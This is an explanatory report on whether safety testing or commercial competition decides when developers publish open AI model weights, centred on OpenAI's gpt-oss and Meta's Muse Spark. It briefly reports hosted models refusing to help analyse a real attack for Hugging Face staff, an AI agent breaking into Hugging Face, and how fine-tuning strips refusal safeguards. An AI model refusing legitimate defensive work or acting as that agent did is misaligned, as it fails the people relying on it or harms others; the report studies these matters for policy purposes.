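# Do safety claims drive decisions to publish AI model weights under competitive pressure?

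## What publishing weights means, and when a safety result changes the choice

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API. Developers that publish weights often cite safety evidence to justify the decision. They may test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, compare it with models already in circulation, or add safeguards meant to withstand attempts to remove them. They also compete with one another, and the most capable open-weight model at the end of 2026 comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It is unclear whether safety evidence changes what developers publish, or whether competitive pressure leads them to decide before the evidence comes in.

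### What a downloader gets

Weights are the numbers that determine how a language model turns its input into text. Training adjusts them, at great expense, until the model does its tasks well. The finished weights are stored in files that are easy to copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers that publish weights withhold the training data and code, so the label "open source" often overstates what they have shared. None of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

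Someone who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware, where the developer sees none of the queries, and can keep the same version for years. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose. Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language or something dangerous. Independence from the developer can be useful. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts that the company's staff asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

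Some models that anyone can download are too large for most people to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, whereas the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Hardware limits who can modify the biggest models, but it protects less than it might seem to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download.

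### Why a release is final

A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten its filters or shut the model down. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for the published copies, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but it could not have changed or removed the copies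 on other people's machines.

Patching fails for the same reason. A developer can fix a hosted model for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model works only for users who install it, and people using the model for harm will not. Monitoring is only slightly more effective. Researchers have tried building identifying marks into models to trace copies, but users can switch off some of these marks and may be able to remove others with further training.

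A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. Any safety work that depends on the developer has to happen before the weights are published.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Hosted services often use filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out. Other safeguards are built into the weights. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 publicly shared models on Hugging Face that users had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards. Fine-tuning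 on harmless examples can also weaken refusals by accident.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives deliberate modification. Researchers usually measure it by the number of training steps an attacker needs to remove the safeguard, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights on a batch of examples. An attacker with enough data and effort can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make the attack require a lot of both. Outside testers have so far broken most safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps.

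With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material, such as technical papers on pathogens, before training begins, so the model never learns it. An attacker then can't use fine-tuning to recover that knowledge and must teach the model the subject from scratch. But a filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone gives it later. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a filtered model answered questions about biological threats once the researchers gave it the relevant text.

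A developer can test how well these protections work by attacking its own model before release. In malicious fine-tuning, the developer retrains the model to be more capable of harm, then measures the result to estimate the worst that outsiders could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such tests among its priorities for open-weight models.

### When a result drives the decision

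A safety result drives a release decision if a different result would have changed whether, when, or in what form the developer published the model. A result can meet or fail this condition regardless of the quality of the evaluation.

The clearest effect a safety result can have is on *whether* the developer publishes the weights. A bad result can lead it to keep them private, or a good one can lead it to release them. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, includes a rule for this. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. The developer releases green models in full and withholds red ones until it has re-evaluated them. In the yellow zone, it restricts access, which affects the *form* of release, or delays it, which affects the *timing*. A change in form might mean a download open only to approved users, or a version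 trained on filtered data.

Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of safety evaluations affecting when weights are published. Z.ai cited the model's potential for misuse and first gave it to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The evaluations drove the timing if worse findings would have delayed the weights longer. That is plausible, but the account comes from Z.ai, and a period of hosted access before publication also brings in customers. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the hosted model, and a delay like that may reflect a safety review, sales or unfinished engineering.

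In a fourth case, the developer has already decided to publish and uses the safety result only to justify that decision publicly. If the tests had gone badly, it would have published anyway and cited something else. To outsiders, this can look the same as a decision that depended on the tests, because the developer releases the same evaluation with the same weights in both cases. A published evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the tests influenced the decision. Better evidence would be a threshold that the developer set before testing, a change it made to the model after a bad result, or a comparable model that it held back.

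### An illustrative decision rule

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show when a safeguard can matter. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real release. Let *V* be the value to the developer of publishing the weights rather than keeping them closed. Let *R* be the expected harm that publication adds, and *w* the weight the developer gives to that harm. The developer publishes if

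*V* > *wR*.

Commey's model has the same structure. A private laboratory picks the release policy with the highest profit minus the share of the harm it takes into account. Comparing "publish" with "keep closed" under that formula gives the rule above, where *V* is the difference in profit, *R* is the difference in harm and *w* is the share. *V* can be large for reasons unrelated to safety. Commey mentions that publishing can win users for the developer's other products, turn a rival's paid product into a cheap commodity, and set a technical standard. A closed model brings in subscription revenue and usage data, which lower *V*.

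If a safeguard removes a share *t* of the added harm, the remaining harm is (1 − *t*)*R*, and the developer publishes if *V* exceeds (1 − *t*)*wR*. The safeguard therefore changes the decision only if *V* lies between (1 − *t*)*wR* and *wR*. The developer withholds the model even with the safeguard if *V* is below that range, and would have published without the safeguard if *V* is above it.

If *wR* = 10 and *t* = 0.5, the safeguard halves the harm and changes the decision only when *V* is between 5 and 10. A developer with *V* = 7 would publish the model with the safeguard but not without it. This is a licensing effect (unrelated to copyright licences), meaning that a safety result makes a developer or government willing to allow a release it would otherwise have refused. A developer with *V* = 12 would publish with or without the safeguard, although the safeguard may still reduce the harm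 that follows.

The safeguard changes the decision over a range of *V* that is *twR* wide, so the range narrows when the safeguard is weak or the developer cares little about harm. If *w* falls to a tenth of its former value, *wR* is 1, and the same safeguard matters only for *V* between 0.5 and 1. Bad news can change the decision by raising the developer's estimate of *R*. If a malicious fine-tuning test raises its estimate of *wR* from 10 to 15, then for any *V* between 10 and 15 the developer withholds a model it would otherwise have released. The developer acts on its own estimates, so a safeguard that it believes has a *t* of 0.5 can change the decision even if attackers can in fact remove it in an afternoon.

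### What a rival's release does to the rule

A rival that publishes a comparable model can raise *V* by reducing the revenue a developer would give up by publishing its own. Developers keep weights closed partly because customers pay for access, and customers pay less when a free alternative exists. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one online marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative price and capability.

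The same release can lower *R*, because people who want to do harm may already have what they need. In Commey's model, publication adds *q*e^(−λ*T*) to an actor's expected capability after *T* years, where *q* is the published model's usefulness to that actor and λ is the yearly rate at which the actor would find a substitute anyway. With Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, publication adds about 39% of *q* at one year. If a rival's release doubled that rate, it would add about 15%. This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. It holds only if the substitute is good enough for the same task and the attacker can run it, so a model that needs 64 chips is a poor substitute for one that needs a single chip.

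Suppose the rival's release adds 2 to every developer's *V* and cuts *wR* from 10 to 8. With *t* still at 0.5, the range of *V* in which the safeguard matters moves from 5–10 to 4–8.

| Developer | *V* before | Decision before | *V* after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Withholds either way | 5 | Publishes only with the safeguard |
| B | 7 | Publishes only with the safeguard | 9 | Publishes either way |
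| C | 12 | Publishes either way | 14 | Publishes either way |

Developer B shows what worries people who doubt safety claims. Before the rival's release, its test results decided whether it published, and afterwards it publishes whatever they show. The change in *V* and the change in the range were both needed for this, because *V* = 9 falls inside the old range and *V* = 7 inside the new one. Developer A would never have published before, but because of competition a safeguard can now change its decision. So some competitive pressure can give safety results more influence over a cautious developer. A second rival release of the same size would end that influence over A too, since its *V* would then be 7 and *wR* only 6.

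### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of a rival's release depends on how good the rival's model is. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability. The best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such scores into time by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached all these levels earlier with models they kept private.

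Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026 for hacking ability, which bears more directly on *R*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that a later model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

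The decision rule compares a model with the open frontier, the highest capability available in any open-weight model at a given date. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, 27 days after Moonshot had published a higher-scoring model. Ergo therefore gave a well-equipped attacker little new general capability, and Amazon could have argued, before testing any safeguard, that *R* was small. A company publishing a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.2 could not argue this, because the release would raise the open frontier by 31 points.

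## The view that safety testing decides releases, and the case of gpt-oss

One view is that developers publish model weights when tests show the risk is acceptable and keep them private when the tests go badly. Developers have reason to do this because they cannot take weights back once published, so they need to know how serious the risks are beforehand. A company that earns money from closed models can also wait for the test results.

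The best-documented example is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. OpenAI postponed the release to run safety tests, trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, and took advice from outside reviewers. It then published the weights and the test results together, and its researchers wrote that the results had contributed to the decision.

### From announcement to release

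OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. On 1 April 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, on its plan to release "a very capable open language model in the coming months". Lightcap attributed the plan to demand from startups and developers, who had told OpenAI that they wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep control of their data. The company announced the release months before it had a finished model to test.

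OpenAI then postponed the launch twice. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* gives the official reason for the first delay in its title, and that reason was unrelated to safety. The second delay came about four weeks later, when reporters expected the launch within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company needed "time to run additional safety tests" (quoted by the reporters Field and Warren) and to review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led research at the company, on why this launch was different: "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn from service.

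The weights came out about three weeks after the planned launch. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion. Both have a permissive licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI judges severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets out levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could already get. The policy commits OpenAI to putting strong enough safeguards on highly capable models before deploying them.

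OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b fell short of High in all three areas the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A serious attacker wouldn't use the ordinary version, so OpenAI also ran malicious fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where it thought extra training could plausibly push the model to High.

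In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't afford to build a model of this quality from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on someone else's. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods.

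This test was harder than the ones developers usually set. Wallace and colleagues point out that earlier open-weight developers mostly reported how often the published model refused unsafe requests, which is little guide to what an attacker can do after removing the refusals. A company that only wanted a reassuring number could have measured only refusals too.

OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general abilities stayed intact, so refusal training gave no protection against an attacker who could retrain the model. They then trained two versions to perform as well as possible, one on biology with access to a web browser and the other at hacking.

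The researchers used OpenAI's o3, a closed model, as a ceiling for comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below High. To find out whether gpt-oss would add anything to what attackers could already download, they also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the tests found

Four of the biology tests compared the models with human experts. One consisted of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Another covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model had to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench was similar but used 52 procedures that scientists had written up from their own work and that were not online.

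| Test | Expert score | Did fine-tuned gpt-oss reach it? | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 20% | Yes | Worse | About equal to all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% or 80%, depending on the standard | Reached 63%, not 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | No | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
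| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | No | Worse | Clearly better |

For tacit knowledge, the lower standard is the score of a strong individual expert, and the higher one is the score the experts' most common answers would get. The one-point lead over o3 is small enough to be noise, and it disappeared when OpenAI repeated the test on the final version of the model for the model card.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

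OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and trained it to use a browser, but it didn't fine-tune the open-weight models it used for comparison. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little danger. Other limitations weaken that conclusion. Most of the tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and an attacker with better data or more elaborate tools might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

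Hacking was a weaker area for the model. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 and was not clearly better than the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of them. They also built five simulated computer networks and asked the models to carry out whole attacks on them, but no model completed an attack without hints.

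The model failed mostly for general reasons. It managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Practice at hacking did little to fix these problems, which suggests that the cyber result depended more on the state of AI agents in mid-2025 than on anything particular to gpt-oss.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, though Wallace and colleagues said it might add a little. They warned that a series of small additions could eventually reach a dangerous level. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

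The phrase "contributed to" is the most direct evidence for the view that testing decides releases, but it is quite modest, since it is compatible with a decisive role or a minor one. In the abstract of the version published at a machine learning conference the next year, Wallace et al. (2026) no longer mention the decision, and write that the results led them to believe the added harm "is limited". The change may be purely editorial, but the later wording fits the experiments better, because they measured the model's abilities and could not measure how its makers would have reacted to a different score.

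### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They read an early draft of the paper, saw results from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and questioned the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

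Some of these changes made the attack stronger. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model lagged furthest behind experts. It also created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the model could not have seen in training. These steps suggest that OpenAI was trying to measure accurately, though the new benchmark also gave it a second test on which every model fell short of the experts.

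METR (2025) published its own account in October. METR had made 17 of the recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. METR classed five of the urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partially addressed. It left the sixth out of its total, which may explain the difference.

The unresolved recommendation was that OpenAI set clear criteria for calling a model High, and it matters more than the count. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High therefore depended heavily on one test and on which expert score OpenAI chose as the standard. For example, every model passed the 63% standard on tacit knowledge but failed the 80% one.

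OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that covers test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. If so, it set the thresholds before it saw the results, which is one of the better signs that a test can influence a decision. But OpenAI didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them, so nobody outside the company can work out what score would have counted as High.

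The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that improved or added tests, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 working days. METR did not assess "the merits of releasing its weights" or the risk from attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. The review is good evidence that OpenAI tested the model competently, but it is not an endorsement of the release, which METR was not in a position to give.

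### Would a bad result have stopped the release?

Under the decision rule, a bad test result would have stopped the release only if it pushed *wR*, the weighted harm, above *V*, the value of publishing. OpenAI has not given a figure for either, but its policy and behaviour give some idea of what it would have done.

The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for models rated High. OpenAI's own researchers had just shown that an attacker could remove the refusals almost completely, and monitoring and bans would not have helped either. If the model had been rated High, OpenAI would have had to withhold the weights, find a much more durable safeguard, or publicly set aside its own policy.

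OpenAI was evidently also willing to apply the High label to a product it wanted to sell. On 17 July 2025, during the delay, it published the safety report for ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it was treating as High in biology. A High result for gpt-oss was possible too, since the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 in biology, and o3 was close to the High threshold.

It was unlikely, though, and OpenAI had reason to know that. The company had built gpt-oss to perform at roughly the level of o4-mini, and it had already tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini. It must have had a fair idea of how the main experiments would turn out when they began, and a test with a predictable result rarely changes a decision.

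Defenders of safety testing can reply that the threshold may have shaped the release before anyone ran a test. If OpenAI chose the size and ability of its open model to keep it below High, safety had a stronger influence than a veto at the end would have had. This is hard to verify, because a company that wanted to protect its paid products would also release a model weaker than its best. OpenAI has not published its reasoning.

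OpenAI would probably still have published gpt-oss if the fine-tuned model had stayed below High but clearly outperformed every other open-weight model in biology. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would "significantly advance the frontier", but it never said how large a lead would count as significant, or that such a lead would block publication. SecureBio's results showed a small lead over the best open-weight model available when its testing began, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

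The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI would probably have withheld gpt-oss if testing had found extreme risk, but the results never came close enough to that point to confirm it. The release would then be an example of the licensing effect. The published record fits this reading but can't establish it, because OpenAI has disclosed no threshold and no earlier version of the model that failed.

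### The July delay and Kimi K2

The delay is the other main piece of evidence. OpenAI postponed the launch only days before the planned date and said the reason was safety. If that was the real reason, safety work changed the timing of a major release.

However, Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 in the same week. The rival explanation is that OpenAI saw a strong free model arrive just before its own and wanted time to improve gpt-oss, or at least to avoid an unflattering comparison. "Additional safety tests" would then have been a respectable reason to give for the delay.

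Several details support OpenAI's account. The company did run safety tests after the postponement. The model card says that OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to its comparisons after they came out partway through the process. The length of the delay also roughly fits. There were 17 working days from the Monday after the postponement to the release, slightly more than the 14 that OpenAI allowed for carrying out a reviewer's recommendation. Neither OpenAI nor METR has published the dates of the review, so the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI also had not cited safety to explain its previous delay, so it wasn't in the habit of using safety as an excuse.

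Some hints point the other way. Shortly before the delay, press reports put the coming model at the level of o3-mini, an older and weaker OpenAI model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it reported that the model surpassed o3-mini and approached o4-mini. The model may have improved during July, or the early description may have been rough. Wallace and colleagues tested a "near-final" version, so OpenAI had not quite finished the model when they began. But they describe that version's abilities as similar to those of the published model, which makes a large late improvement less likely.

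Internal OpenAI records would be better evidence. Dated copies of the model would show whether OpenAI kept training it for general ability between early July and August. A test plan written before Kimi K2 appeared, or a record of the Safety Advisory Group asking for more time, would support the safety explanation, while internal messages about Moonshot would support the competitive one. Such documents sometimes become public. Willison (2026) reproduces a 2022 email, disclosed in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Altman argued for releasing a small open model partly to discourage rivals.

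Both explanations could be true. A company that already wanted more safety tests would find it easier to delay if a rival had just spoiled its launch.

Kimi K2, which may have delayed the release, also made it easier for OpenAI to say that publication was safe, and this second effect is better documented. When SecureBio did its assessment, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed it. OpenAI then tested the two newer models, found them competitive with its own, and cited them in concluding that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. If OpenAI had launched in mid-July as planned, this part of its safety case would have been weaker.

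### What OpenAI has published since

If safety testing decides releases, OpenAI should keep publishing weights when its models pass the tests and stop when they don't. It has published few since August 2025, and none for a new general-purpose language model.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two more open-weight models that October, both versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort content according to a safety policy. In 2026 the company released Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text so that users can remove it. LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists it under the same permissive licence as gpt-oss. Neither release raises the question that gpt-oss raised, because a tool for labelling text gives an attacker very little.

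Other sources confirm the gap in OpenAI's open-weight releases. A Chinese news report from August 2026, Sina's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：担心人工智能会被少数强势主体掌控* (2026), names only the two gpt-oss models as OpenAI's open-weight releases. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from the same month, still used the year-old gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of the company's new chip. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models but no new open-weight model.

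OpenAI does not appear to have explained why. For its strongest models, safety is a sufficient reason to withhold the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and the company could not enforce them on copies that other people run.

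This does not explain why OpenAI hasn't published a smaller model. A modest improvement on gpt-oss might still pass the tests the original passed, and other companies' open-weight models have since moved far ahead of it, which would make the added risk easier to defend. If safety were the only obstacle, OpenAI would probably have at least tried. It may have done so privately and disliked the results, or it may have decided that another free model would bring it too little benefit.

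OpenAI has continued to support open weights in public. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories and notes that OpenAI joined late. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". She doubts that OpenAI acted mainly on principle and suggests that it feared government control over which models companies may offer.

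The letter OpenAI signed did not commit it to anything about its own weights. OpenAI has not reported withholding a successor to gpt-oss because of test results. Such a decision would be a clear sign that testing governs its releases.

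## The view that competition and business strategy decide releases

The opposing view is that companies publish or withhold weights for commercial and national reasons, then build a safety case for that choice. This can be true even if nobody fakes a test, because executives may settle the strategy long before a model exists, and safety staff then test the model that the strategy calls for. On this view, the value of publishing (*V* in the decision rule) is usually so high or so low that no likely test result would change the choice.

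Supporters of this view have to explain refusals as well as releases. They can, because publishing weights has commercial costs as well as benefits.

### What a company gains by publishing

In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said many AI companies invest in open models for reasons that include "brand, recruiting, and attracting a developer ecosystem". Programmers who adopt a model write tools for it and find its faults, and the company can use their work in its own products. It can also recruit people who already know its technology. Some businesses that start with the free model may later pay for a stronger one. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, quotes Greg Brockman describing gpt-oss as "complementary to the other products that we release".

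Publishing a model can also push down rivals' prices. If a free model does most of what a paid one does, the seller of the paid model has to charge less or lose customers. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese open models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome.

The publisher gains most from this if it earns its money elsewhere. Nvidia publishes some open-weight models and sells the chips that AI models run on. Forlini points out that capable free models bring Nvidia more customers while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. A free model can also discourage competitors, as Altman argued in his 2022 email.

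Executives also present open models as a source of national influence. Developers abroad who build on an American model are likely to adopt the tools and defaults that come with it. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the centre of open-source AI must stay in the United States and expects Chinese developers to use Meta's model.

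### What a company gives up

Publishing a model's weights mainly costs a company revenue, because any cloud company can then host the model and sell access to it without having paid for the training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside platforms that offered the model on its first day. Meta can afford this because it earns most of its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that giving away Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, did not undercut its revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models.

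OpenAI sells access to its models. When it kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, one reason it gave was that "commercializing the technology helps us pay for our ongoing AI research". Another was that keeping the model closed made it easier to respond to misuse.

Publishing a model's weights can also give away technical ideas, because anyone who runs the model needs to know how its parts fit together. A company can limit this loss by building the open model from familiar parts. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI did this deliberately with gpt-oss. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that it let OpenAI help outside developers without putting its core business at risk.

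These costs and benefits give a company reason to keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. OpenAI did this in 2025, and Meta and Alibaba were doing the same by the end of 2026. But a company guided by safety would often make the same choice, since its most capable model is usually also its most dangerous. The pattern alone therefore can't show whether the motive was commercial or safety. Cases where a company changed its release policy are more useful, because we can check what else had changed.

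### Altman's remark after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that approached the abilities of the best American models at much lower cost. On January 31, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Altman about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed "a different open source strategy" (quoted in full in Willison, 2025). In the same session he said of competition with DeepSeek, "We will produce better models, but we will maintain less of a lead", according to *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

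This is some of the best evidence that competition comes before safety in release decisions. Altman did not mention a new safeguard or a reassuring test result. OpenAI's safety argument for keeping GPT-3 closed was that the company could not adjust access to an open model if it turned out to have harmful uses. That was still true in 2025, but by then DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

News reports often left out the rest of Altman's answer, in which he said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was "not our current highest priority". Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the explanation, because business customers wanted the flexibility of open models and OpenAI's narrowing lead made a fully closed approach harder to justify. DeepSeek's release may also have lowered OpenAI's estimate of *R*. Altman's remark suggests that competition helped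 put an open model on OpenAI's agenda, but it can't show that OpenAI would have published one regardless of the test results.

Goldman reports that when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it declined to compare the model with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's on general ability and left that to outsiders. Its safety case, however, relied partly on comparisons with Chinese models. A strong rival makes a new model look less impressive but also less risky, so OpenAI had reason to make the comparison in its safety case but not when describing general ability.

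### Meta's changing position

Meta has given more reasons for releasing model weights than most companies, and they have changed several times. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". He argued that it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and he also wanted it to become the industry standard. By July 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that Zuckerberg had become more cautious, warning of new safety risks and saying Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta had just reorganised its AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

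That unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights closed. The model was available only on Meta's website and app and, in a private trial, to selected developers. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the safety tests but gave no reason for withholding the weights. The company said it hoped to open-source future versions.

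Wang later gave a safety reason. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk", according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

Within three weeks of launching Muse Spark, Meta published evidence that it had a good reason, under its own rules, to keep the model closed. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's researchers concluded that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological misuse. Meta's policy allowed a launch only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". The safeguards it chose included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. If Meta had released the weights, only the refusals would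 have come with them, and users could have trained those away.

Some results in the same report complicate the safety explanation. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on what it calls high-risk bottlenecks, the difficult steps in causing harm with chemical or biological agents. The strongest of the open models did about as well as Muse Spark.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
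|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

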